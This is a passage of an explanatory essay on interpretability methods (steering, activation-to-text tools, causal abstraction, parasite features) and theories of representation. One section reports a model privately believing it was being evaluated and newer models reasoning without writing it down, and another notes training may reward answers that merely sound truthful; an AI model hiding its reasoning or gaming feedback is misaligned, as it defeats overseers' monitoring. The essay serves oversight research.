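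Their main example is a model's refusal to answer harmful requests. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse, we can decode refusal from that layer. But those activations may not cause the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something that affects both. If replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses, we know that intervening there affects refusal in the conditions we tested. We still don't know whether we have found the model's own mechanism for refusing, or whether the effect will hold for a new kind of *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get round the refusal.

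Several hypotheses can predict the same results. Joshi and colleagues call such a set an *equivalence class*. They compare it to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. A direction that makes a model refuse might encode harm, disapproval, or just the opening words of an apology. If these occur together in every test, steering can't separate them. Stich's example of the rat with a light and two switches raises the same problem.

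The idle feature is a further possibility, and a little algebra shows how easy it is to make one. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a model computes its token scores by multiplying its final activations, a, by a matrix, W, which has one row for each token. Steering at this point gives

W(a + αd) = Wa + αWd

If we choose d to be the row for "coffee", the score of "coffee" rises by α|d|². With a large enough α, the model will write "coffee", even if its activations never normally vary in that direction. The result shows how the model turns activations into words, but not whether it uses this direction to represent coffee. Some other intervention tests are so permissive that any model can pass them.

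Chalmers raises a related doubt about a feature that Anthropic labelled "sycophancy", which is active when Claude flatters the user. People can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept, so the feature may correspond to a trait or habit of the model rather than a thought about sycophancy. Steering would make the model more sycophantic on either interpretation.

Joshi and colleagues conclude that we need evidence from the top rung to determine what a feature means, and that such evidence is largely out of reach without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic about some counterfactuals. A researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed and see exactly what the model would have done, which nobody could do with the jay. It is harder to find out what the model would have done if a request had been harmless but otherwise the same, because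 that requires a way to change the harm and nothing else. Even then, the answer would describe another effect. It would shrink the equivalence class, perhaps enough for practical purposes, but might still leave more than one content.

A well-chosen combination of evidence can shrink the class considerably. Chalmers describes a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to play the board game Othello. The researchers could tell from its activations whether a given square held a black tile. When they changed the activations to those for a white tile, the network made moves that suited a white tile there. The natural activity and the intervention both supported assigning the same content. The rules of the game determined which moves were suitable, so the researchers could not adjust that standard afterwards.

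### Translating activations into text

Some newer tools describe a whole list of activations without first dividing it into features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) train two language models together. One turns activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. The two models score better the closer the recovered activations are to the originals.

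A vague description should score badly, because it would give the second model too little information. But training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so the two models could in principle develop a private code in which "a rainy street" stood for coffee, and score just as well. Both begin as copies of the model under study and so start out using words in the usual way, which probably makes such a code less likely. The descriptions became more informative during training, and came to include facts such as a user's occupation when the context implied it.

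Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being evaluated, although it had not written so. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods, including other interpretability techniques and changes to the prompt. Those checks are better evidence than a good reconstruction score, because descriptions in a private code would be unlikely to pass them.

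Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, reverses the task. Feng's tool takes a direction and writes text that should strongly activate it. Anyone can check the result by running the text through the original model and measuring the angle between its activations, a, and the direction, d:

cos(a, d) = (a · d) / (|a| |d|)

A value near 1 means they point almost the same way. The tool found text that activated 89 per cent of a set of autoencoder features not used in its training. It also identified the concepts behind steering directions about as well as Anthropic's tool.

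This check reliably shows whether a text activates the direction, but someone still has to say what the texts have in common. If the tool generated ten passages about coffee shops for the "coff" feature, all ten could pass, and a reader would probably give the feature the wrong label again. Asking for the strongest examples might make this mistake more likely, if coffee activates the feature more strongly than coffins do.

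The *Jacobian lens*, another of Anthropic's tools, reads concepts from the middle layers of a model. It uses Jacobians, tables of how much a small change in each activation would change the numbers computed later. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that gives less weight to activations that produce poor readings and filters out tokens that seem spurious. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. This filtering is reasonable if the rule for what counts as spurious is fixed before anyone sees the readings. Removing tokens because they don't fit the expected explanation would make the readings easier to understand but less informative.

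Anthropic now wants more from methods that inspect activations directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but now focuses more on research that could help with safety within about 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate unwanted behaviour by its models, and the explanation often depends on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Another is that people may catch fewer problems by reading what models write. Lindsey treats this as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy these methods.

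The concern is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Unwritten reasoning makes activation-to-text tools harder to check, since researchers have no written reasoning to compare with a tool's description. They can still test what the description predicts. If it indicates that a model has recognised that it is being tested, they can remove the signs of a test from the prompt and see whether the description and the model's behaviour both change.

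## When an intervention test cannot fail

Suppose researchers remove the signs of a test from a prompt, and the description still indicates that the model believes it is being tested. They could conclude that the description is wrong or that they missed a sign. They may well have missed one, but if their only reason to think so is that the description didn't change, then no change to the prompt could have counted against the description. An experiment tests a claim only if we can tell what the experiment changed without relying on that claim.

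*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) shows that this problem affects causal models in general. The paper uses *actions* for what people do in the world and *interventions* for changes to the variables of a mathematical model. The model predicts the effects of interventions, so to test it we need an *interpretation*, a rule for deciding which actions count as which interventions.

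### Omar and Sofia

Jørgensen and colleagues imagine a conversation between Omar and Sofia. Omar has measured two normally distributed quantities, A and B. Both have a mean of 0, A has a variance of 1, B has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. He is sure that nothing else influences both of them, but he doesn't know which one causes the other. Two models fit his data equally well:

In the first model, A causes B, so A varies by itself and B = A + noise with variance 1. In the second, B causes A, so B varies by itself and A = B/2 + noise with variance 0.5.

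Setting B to 5 should show which model is right. If A causes B, this won't affect A, which will still have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If B causes A, A will have a mean of 5/2 = 2.5 and a variance of 0.5.

Sofia believes that A causes B, and she asks Omar to set B to 5. After his first attempt B still varies, so she reasonably asks him to try again. After his second, B is always 5 but A is always 1, and Sofia says he must have intervened on A as well. Eventually Omar does something that leaves B at 5 and A with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and Sofia concludes that she was right.

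If Omar had found a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 0.5, exactly as the other model predicts, she could still have kept her model by saying again that he had disturbed A. Her prediction is now that if Omar sets B to 5 without changing the distribution of A, A will keep the distribution it had before, which is true whichever variable is the cause.

Someone who thinks that B causes A could protect that model in the same way. She would accept an action as an intervention on B only if A still depended on B as usual, and she would dismiss Omar's final result as interference with A. No further experiment would force either of them to change their mind.

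Jørgensen and colleagues call an interpretation circular if it counts an action as an intervention exactly when the results match what the model predicts for that intervention. They call a model *interventionally valid* if its prediction is correct whenever an action counts as an intervention. Under the circular interpretation, every model that fits the observational data (data from a system nobody has interfered with) is interventionally valid, because the interpretation excludes every case in which the prediction would have been wrong.

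Excluding an action is sometimes justified. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a study that pays inactive people to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week and measures their heart health before and after. If the participants took up rigorous exercise to compensate, the study would no longer show what smoking does by itself. But we don't need to measure their hearts to find out whether they exercised. By contrast, Sofia's only evidence that Omar interfered with A is that A did not do what she predicted.

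### Four requirements that lead to circularity

It might seem easy to write a better rule than Sofia's. Jørgensen and colleagues consider four requirements that look reasonable:

- Matching: if an action has exactly the effects that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- Uniqueness: an action does not count as two interventions for which the model makes different predictions.
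- Independence: whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions we are considering.
- No new dependencies: if an action makes variables depend on each other in ways that the model's causal graph rules out, it does not count as an intervention.

They prove that any interpretation that meets all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the data. Suppose that one of Omar's actions counts as setting B to 5. The action created no forbidden dependency, so some intervention in the model, perhaps a complicated one on both A and B, predicts exactly what he observed. By matching, his action counts as that intervention. By independence, it still counts as setting B to 5 after we add that intervention to our list. By uniqueness, the two interventions must have the same predicted effects. So the prediction for setting B to 5 must have been correct,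 whatever Omar observed.

A model can therefore fail only if we give up one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues examine five ways to do this.

| Rule | Requirement given up | What happens to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Count only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes | Matching | A model can fail if an action only alters how a variable depends on its causes |
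| Check only the variables that the intervention should set, whatever else changes | Uniqueness | A model can fail if an action changes several variables at once |
| Choose between interventions by a fixed ranking | Independence | A model can fail, but nobody has found a use for this rule |
| Allow actions that create new dependencies | No new dependencies | A model can fail only if its graph leaves some variables unconnected |
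| Count only the simplest action that sets the variable | Matching and uniqueness | The result depends on how we measure simplicity |

If we check only the variable B, Omar's second action counts as setting B to 5, and it refutes Sofia's model because A was always 1. But it also refutes the opposite model, which predicted a mean of 2.5. Jørgensen and colleagues warn that a rule this strict can reject sensible models when people can act on a system in many ways. Counting only perfect interventions is too lenient here, because an action that fixes both A and B can count as a perfect intervention on both, so Sofia could still use her excuse.

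The restriction to perfect interventions works better in another of their examples. Suppose that each extra unit of LDL cholesterol raises a person's heart disease score by 2, and each extra unit of HDL cholesterol lowers it by 1. If the two vary independently and by the same amount, people with one more unit of total cholesterol will score 0.5 higher on average. A model that treats total cholesterol as a single cause predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the score by 0.5. But an action that raises LDL by 1 without changing HDL raises total cholesterol by 1 and the score by 2, so the model's prediction is wrong. Under the circular interpretation, we would have to say that the action also affected heart disease directly, so the result would not count against the model.

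The rule about simple actions is closer to what we would say about the smokers, since smoking and taking up exercise is more complicated than just smoking. But people can disagree about what is simple. Suppose someone who goes left can stop at any of three spots, with rewards of +1, −1 and +1, and a model predicts that going left earns +1 two thirds of the time. The prediction is correct if the simplest way to go left is to choose a spot at random, but wrong if it is to take the shortest walk, which ends at the middle spot and always earns −1.

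Scientists usually avoid these disputes because they share protocols and background knowledge about what counts as a proper experiment. Jørgensen and colleagues doubt that such agreement exists everywhere. For example, developers could try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. Researchers have no shared intuition about whether these count as the same intervention on honesty.

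### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers can at least say exactly which numbers they changed inside a neural network. *Causal abstraction* is a framework that uses such changes to test whether a network carries out a simpler algorithm. Suppose we think a language model adds two-digit numbers the way children learn to, with a variable that records whether to carry a one. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 requires carrying a one, but 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If we ran the algorithm on 27 + 64 but replaced its carry with the zero from 18 + 11, it would output 81.

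To test the network, we run it on both sums. We then take the part of the second run's activations that supposedly holds the carry and put it into the first run, which is a form of patching. If the network answers 81, it has behaved as the algorithm would. Researchers repeat this with many pairs of inputs and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, which *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines as the proportion of pairs for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

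Jørgensen and colleagues point out that causal abstraction usually leads to an infinite regress. We decide whether an action changed a high-level variable by asking whether it changed the corresponding low-level ones, but deciding that requires a still lower level. Neural networks are an exception because engineers built them as causal models, and nobody disputes what it means to replace one activation with another. At this level, even the circular interpretation is harmless because we already know which causal model is correct.

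We still have to say which activations hold the carry. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that two models can agree under matching interventions without this telling us where the low-level model represents each high-level variable. For that we need an alignment between variables and parts of the network. A variable may be spread over many neurons, so researchers use an *alignment map*, φ, an invertible function that rewrites the activations as a new list of coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the carry, swap them, and convert the result back into activations:

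z = φ(a), then swap the carry's coordinates to get z′, then a′ = φ⁻¹(z′)

In the most common method, *distributed alignment search*, a computer leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the map φ until swaps produce the answers that the algorithm predicts. This resembles what Sofia did. The map determines what counts as changing the carry, and training selects a map because it makes the predictions come true. But researchers then test the finished map on new pairs of inputs, a test Sofia never had to pass.

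### When the map can be arbitrarily complex

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is empty if φ can be any invertible function. For any network and any algorithm, there is a map under which every swap gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. The theorem has five assumptions:

1. It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with strings of text.
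2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions show how such a map could work. Because different inputs produce different activations, the map can identify the input and compute every variable in the algorithm. A swap then creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can convert back into whatever activations produce the required answer. The map has become a lookup table for the algorithm, and the network only reads out the answers. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

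They also showed that a computer can learn such maps in practice. In one task, a language model reads a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has a variable that records the order of the names, and swapping this variable should make the network answer with the other name. The researchers tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task, but the researchers could align the algorithm with models of every size. When the models had random weights, the alignment was 100 per cent accurate at every size.

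The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around step 3,000 of training. With an eight-layer map, accuracy was nearly perfect both before and after that step. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. A network with random weights has no method for completing the sentence, so the success must have come from the map.

In a second task, the network must judge whether two pairs of inputs are alike, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With linear maps, which can only rotate or reflect the space of activations, accuracy was much lower in the network's third layer than in the first two. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network stops representing the matches in an accessible form by the third layer. However, the most complex non-linear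 maps also exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

One algorithm for this task, which only copied the first input, stayed at around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Further experiments suggested that the maps were too small, because the network's activations seemed to contain the information. So the test can still fail in practice, but a failure may be due more to the map than to the network.

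### Limits on the map and tests on new data

An obvious reply is to allow only simple maps. In the task about names, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only for the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, which is how a good test should behave. Sutter and colleagues find this reasoning appealing but admit that they can't justify it formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so they too may have learned part of the task.

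There is growing evidence that networks encode some information non-linearly, and a map limited to linear functions could miss it. If we allow more complex maps to find this information, we risk finding things that aren't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network encodes the relevant feature linearly, and otherwise some compromise between accuracy and complexity.

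Researchers had a similar argument about *probes*, small models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount in *Mechanistic?* that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines, simpler probes and ways to account for a probe's complexity but, according to Sutter and colleagues, never settled how complex a probe should be. Causal abstraction was supposed to improve on probes because it changes the activations instead of only reading them, but it has the same problem.

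Another reply is to test the map on inputs that differ more from those used to train it. The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with others, its accuracy was low. A lookup table would also fail, since it has no entries for new names. A map for the order of the names should work for Juana and Kristi even if it was trained on Tom and Mary.

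This reply is more convincing than the other because it doesn't require us to know in advance how networks encode information. But someone has to choose the new inputs, and a map that works for new names might still fail for new kinds of sentence. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly which quantity they are estimating, which manipulations it concerns, and which hypotheses their evidence can't separate. A researcher who has done this can't dismiss a failure on new names by saying she was only interested in the old ones.

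### A linear map that joins unrelated directions

Some of the same researchers later found that even linear maps can pass the test for the wrong reason. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, begin with a rule that no competent English speaker follows: use "is" after a masculine subject and "are" after a feminine one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They imagine a language model with one extra neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything the model writes.

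Some invented numbers show how a map can still use the gender neuron. Let g be that neuron's activation, and let n be the activation that controls the verb. The verb is plural only if n is above 0. Both subjects are singular, so n is −0.5 in both sentences. The map replaces g and n with their sum and their difference, and the test swaps only the sum.

| | g | n | Sum (g + n) | Difference (g − n) |
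|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence about a man | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| Sentence about a woman | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Man's sentence with the woman's sum | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row n has risen to 0.5, so the model writes "are". Swapping the other way leaves n at −1.5, and the model writes "is". The subject's gender appears to control the verb only because the map joins a direction that detects gender to a direction that steers the verb. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the detecting direction separates the two groups of inputs clearly enough, relative to how far the activations must move to change the output. Under stricter assumptions, the same is true of rotations.

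They then found a parasite feature for gender and verbs in a real model, Pythia 1B, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Nobody would have believed in that feature, but the carry is more worrying because an interpretability benchmark had proposed it as a plausible part of how models add. In Llama 3.1 8B, Sutter and colleagues found a two-dimensional subspace that let them control whether the model behaved as if it had carried a one. But when they removed the subspace, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Removing random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1 per cent.

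The maps could also use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten. No method of addition would do that, so a change of exactly ten is weaker evidence for a carry variable than it first appears. The model may still have such a variable, perhaps encoded non-linearly, but passing the swap test did not show that this subspace encodes it.

It is harder to say in general what makes a feature a parasite. Makelov and colleagues described a similar illusion in 2024 and attributed it to interventions that use directions the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that using such directions isn't always misleading. Sutter and colleagues instead attribute the illusion to combining two directions that operate independently in the network, but they admit that this independence is difficult to define. In the grammatical case, we know that gender and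 number are separate. For the carry, Sutter and colleagues relied on the ablation and on the geometry of the subspace. The detecting and steering directions were at right angles, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the two directions were aligned and each sentence already lay in the region that produced its verb.

### How much of this applies to feature labels

Neither Sofia nor Omar knew exactly what he had done, so she could say that he had disturbed A. A researcher who steers a feature knows what she added to the activations, and anyone with the same model can repeat it. She also adds a single direction that she chose beforehand, so she has much less freedom than a computer learning an alignment map, and the theorem about arbitrary maps doesn't apply to her directly.

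But she can know the numbers without knowing which concept she changed. If steering the coffee feature produces hot tea, and she says, with only the tea as evidence, that she must have changed some other variable too, then like Sofia she is using the label to decide which experiments count as tests of it.

Besides fixing the strengths and prompts beforehand, she can look for evidence of interference that doesn't depend on what the model wrote. In their 2026 paper, Sutter and colleagues discuss a finding by Grant and colleagues that interventions can activate directions a network doesn't use in its ordinary computation. If the steered activations are far outside the range that ordinary text produces, she has a reason to discard the result, whether or not the model recommended coffee.

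Parasite features are a problem even for a researcher who does all this. Sutter and colleagues suggest that a sparse autoencoder might merge a detecting direction and a steering direction into one feature. If one direction detected coffee and the other made the model write about coffee, the merged feature would be active on passages about espresso, and steering with it would make the model write about coffee. It would pass both kinds of test even if the model never used the first direction to decide what to write. Ablation is a further check, because removing such a feature should make little difference to what the model writes about espresso. But networks sometimes compensate for a missing part, so a small difference is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model wasn't using the feature.

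## Whether training gives features a function

Ablation, steering and swaps can help researchers choose a label for a feature. But a feature might also have content that doesn't depend on anyone labelling it. Dretske's account suggests where this content could come from. On his account, a state in the jay's brain gets its content when learning puts the state in control of a movement because of what the state indicates. Training also changes the connections in a neural network, and it may recruit features in the same way.

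### Recruitment in four steps

In the simplest case, a network has one output, y, which is the sum of each feature's activation multiplied by a weight, the strength of that feature's connection to the output. Let t be the target, the output that counts as correct for a given example. A common measure of error is

E = ½(t − y)²

For a feature with activation a and weight w, the slope of E with respect to w is −(t − y)a. To reduce the error, the training program moves w a little in the opposite direction:

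change in w = η(t − y)a

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the steps. The feature's weight changes only when the feature is active. It grows when the output is too low and shrinks when the output is too high.

Suppose the output should be 1 for passages about coffee and 0 for all others. One feature is active only in passages about coffee, and another only in passages set in the morning. Activations are either 0 or 1, both weights start at 0, and η is 0.5.

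| Step | Passage | Coffee feature | Morning feature | Target | Output | Target minus output | New coffee weight | New morning weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coffee at breakfast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | A jog at dawn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Coffee after dinner | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Coffee at breakfast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

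The first passage raises both weights equally, because both features are active. The passage about the jog then lowers the morning feature's weight, and the one about coffee after dinner raises the coffee feature's weight. In the fourth step, neither weight changes because the output is already correct, even though the coffee feature is active and the target is 1. So a feature's weight grows only if the feature correlates with what the output still gets wrong. With more passages of these three kinds, the coffee weight would approach 1 and the morning weight would approach 0.

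This looks a lot like recruitment. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule of nearly the same form for conditioning in animals. The basic rule for the last layer of a language model also has this form. Here the output is the probability the model gives to a token, and the target is 1 for the token that came next and 0 for every other token.

The jay's C already occurred near bitter butterflies before the bad meal, whereas a network's features acquire most of their correlations during training. The program also adjusts the earlier weights that produce a feature's activation, by an amount that depends on (t − y)w. What a feature indicates therefore affects its connection to the output, and that connection affects what the feature later indicates. This isn't circular because, as with the room and its heater, each affects the other at a later time.

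It may matter more that someone chose the training targets, much as an engineer chose the thermostat's metal strip. But nobody decided that this particular feature should detect coffee. It acquired that role because it reduced the error, so it is more like C than like the metal strip.

Training can explain the weights of much larger networks in the same way. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a system called SmartCredit that gives a mortgage applicant, Lucie, a credit score of 550. It has ten layers of 128 neurons and about 150,000 connections. With different training data, the same initial network could have learned to assess people's political affiliation. Lucie still wants to know why she got 550. In Dretske's terms, the training was a structuring cause of her score, but she is asking about the triggering cause.

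### What the content explains after training

Baker would ask what the coffee feature's content explains. The rule for changing a weight uses only an activation, a target and an output, so it gives the same result whether or not the feature means anything. If the feature means "coffee" because training recruited it, that meaning doesn't explain why training recruited it.

The fact that training is gradual doesn't help either. The coffee feature may already have had a little meaning by the third step, but its weight then rose by 0.25 because the feature was active and the output was 0.5 too low. The earlier rise in its weight affected that output, but a weight of 0.5 typed in by hand would have had the same effect.

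The rule also supports Hofmann and Schulte's claim that co-instantiation does the work, since each step depends on what was active on one occasion.

Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the output depends only on them and the input. The feature's content can still help explain success. If the feature is active for a passage about espresso, the output is right because the passage is about coffee. The same weight leads to a mistake if the feature is active for a passage about a coffin, and we have a reason to call this a mistake because of the target.

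Wu would want more than this. Wu accepts that training can produce statistical encodings, which compress regularities in data, without any prior content. But the richer kind of representation that interests Wu requires the system's own organisation, not just an observer, to register its errors. In the coffee network, a separate program computes the error during training, and nothing computes it afterwards. Wu's requirement seems too strict, though. A jay that turns away from a harmless mimic never finds out that it was wrong, but C has still misrepresented the mimic.

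### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three testable conditions for a trained model to represent a property. A pattern of activations should carry information about the property, the model should use that information to perform its task, and it should be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition.

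To test for information, a researcher trains a probe for the property and checks it on new inputs. If Z is the property, h the activations and H a measure of uncertainty, the information is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

The probe's average error is at least as large as H(Z | h), so a small error guarantees that h contains a certain amount of information about Z, but it doesn't show that the model uses any of that information.

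To test whether a model uses information about a property, a researcher removes some of that information from the activations and checks whether the output gets worse. The intervention has to make every plausible probe for that property less certain while leaving probes for other properties nearly unchanged. The output also has to get worse in the expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99 per cent of the time and "are" 1 per cent. If removing information about whether the subject is singular makes the two equally likely, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead switches to "was" 99 per cent of the time and "were" 1 per cent, the result doesn't support this, even if "was" is a worse answer.

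Harding suggests that an unexpected result like this is evidence that the intervention disturbed some other property. Sofia said the same when Omar's results didn't suit her. Harding's version is better because probes for the other properties can show whether they changed. But a researcher who blames a property she has no probe for is doing what Sofia did.

Harding's example of misrepresentation involves BERT, a language model from 2018, further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. She changes the activations so that the probes' outputs shift towards the correct answer, "noun", while trying to leave everything else unchanged. If her suspicion is right, BERT should become more likely to accept the sentence.

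Suppose the probability of acceptance rises from 0.2 to 0.7. This counts as an improvement only because we know the sentence is grammatical, and the change to the activations counts as a correction only because we know "waltzes" is a noun here. Someone who was wrong about both would conclude from the same numbers that the researcher had spoiled an accurate representation. An intervention can show what an activation leads to, but we need something else to determine what it should have led to. Steering also can't show whether the "coff" feature is wrong to respond to "coffin", because steering has the same effects whether the feature's function is to detect coffee or the letters "coff".

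Harding supplies the standard by stipulating a task and a measure of how good each output is. This works for an experiment, but it makes representation relative to the researcher's choice of task. Harding also mentions Shea's idea that learning can give a system its functions, which would replace that choice with a fact about the network's history. That fact may be complicated, because developers train a model in several stages with different objectives, and people then use it for tasks it wasn't trained for.

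Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, would drop the third condition. On Yetman's account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman argues that correct representation doesn't guarantee success. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that gets only the highways right.

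These cases show that success depends on more than accuracy. But we already need a standard of correctness to say that the second map is mostly wrong, so the cases give us no reason to do without one.

Yetman's account says that a system can exploit information when its behaviour can depend on the state "in a content-relevant way", so the definition may also look circular. We can avoid the circle by restating the condition without the word "content". If the state supposedly represents streets, we can ask whether changing it alters the driver's route in ways that suit a different arrangement of streets. We still have to say which changes in the route suit which streets.

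### Which theories of content the methods assume

Chalmers also matches particular methods to the information and use principles. Probing relies on information, and researchers sometimes add interventions as a check. The Eiffel Tower experiment relies almost entirely on use. An activation counts as representing that the tower is in Paris because of its effect on the output, regardless of what normally produces the activation. For Chalmers, a theory of content has to allow for misrepresentation, but the possibility of misrepresentation doesn't help determine a state's content, as information and use do.

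Theories based on information also differ in which correlations they count. Some use correlations in a state's present surroundings, while teleological theories use those in the environment where evolution or learning took place. Suppose a feature was active almost only for coffee during training, but undertakers now use the model and most of the feature's activations come from mentions of coffins. The feature would have a new content under a theory based on present correlations, but under a teleological theory it would still represent coffee and would now usually be wrong.

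Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should make such assumptions explicit. They point out that "feature" sometimes means part of a network (the vehicle) and sometimes a property of the input (the content), such as being about the Golden Gate Bridge. Separating the two divides one vague question into two: what a model represents, and which parts of the model represent it. We can then ask whether a vehicle's content depends on its inputs, its effects, the training examples or its relations to other vehicles.

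They also give examples of philosophers improving experiments. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes for a model's "beliefs" failed to generalise, and argued that a state isn't a belief unless the system uses it appropriately. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to check that the states they found affected the model's outputs. This is good evidence that philosophers can help researchers design better tests, but weaker evidence for any particular theory of content, because philosophers who disagree about what content is could have asked for the same tests.

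### Functions concerning text or the world

If a feature gets its function from training, that function depends on what training rewards. Most language models first learn to predict the next token. The target is whatever someone actually wrote, so training reinforces the prediction of a common false sentence in the same way as that of a true one.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system with access only to text can't learn what the text means. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to imitate the messages. It might reply sensibly to a message about coconuts despite never having come across one.

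In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) uses training history to decide what counts as success. If Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people write. For a model that has learned only to predict text, that answer would still be a success.

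Developers usually train models further on human judgements of their answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its scores then guide the language model's training. Williams concludes that this training can give a model tasks that include telling the truth, because the people comparing the answers consider what they mean. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) similarly argue that some models have the causal and historical connections to the world that their internal states need to be about it. They don't claim that these models understand anything. Rhee (2026) reports in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the 2026 version of their paper requires a state to carry information about the world and to have a history of selection that gave it the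 function of doing so.

Human feedback rewards answers that people judge to be true. If a false answer convinces them, training reinforces it as strongly as a true one, so the model's function could be to tell the truth or only to sound truthful. Millikan's kind of theory favours telling the truth if true answers explain why the feedback worked as it did, which is more plausible for questions that the judges could check. Developers also train models on programming tasks with automatic tests. Their results don't depend on what anyone believes, although a program can pass the tests and still be wrong.

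A model trained only to predict text might represent the world because doing so helps it predict. Williams describes a model that has to imitate someone who is bad at geography. It might start from the real capital and then produce a plausible mistake, or it might rely only on which words people tend to write together. To find out, we could adjust the model's activations to match more closely either the real relations between countries and capitals or the patterns in text, and see which change improves its predictions more.

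We would still have to decide what counts as helping. Suppose that a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each as the capital of Australia, while people write "Canberra" 60 per cent of the time and "Sydney" 40 per cent. An intervention raises the probability of "Canberra" to 0.9. If the task is to give the true answer, the model has improved. If the task is to predict text, the usual measure of error for a probability p of "Canberra" is

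−[0.6 ln p + 0.4 ln(1 − p)]

This rises from about 0.69 to 0.98, so the same intervention has made the model worse.

The problem also arises in real experiments. In a 2023 study that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues pushed a model's activations away from those that matched a city's real location, and the model became worse at naming the city's country. But they judged the answers by whether they were true, although the model had been trained only to predict text. They also did not compare this effect with the effect of disrupting a match between activations and patterns in text. The study shows that the activations affected the model's answers, but not that the model was using them as a map of the world.

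Other philosophers think language itself connects models to the world. People can refer to Napoleon without having met him, because other people have passed the name down. Rhee argues that language models can inherit reference in a similar way, since human dealings with the world shape language and training turns the patterns of language into numbers. This may explain how the word "coffee" in a model's output refers to coffee, but it doesn't determine which feature has the function of detecting coffee, or whether the "coff" feature made a mistake.

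*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that theories equating representation with carrying information present no special obstacle to models representing things, because a model's activations can carry information about cats. But Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign of a nearby coconut. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues instead that a language model represents a class of appropriate text that its makers have constructed. However, Ruyant is asking what the whole model is a model of, and a model of text could still have parts that represent cities.

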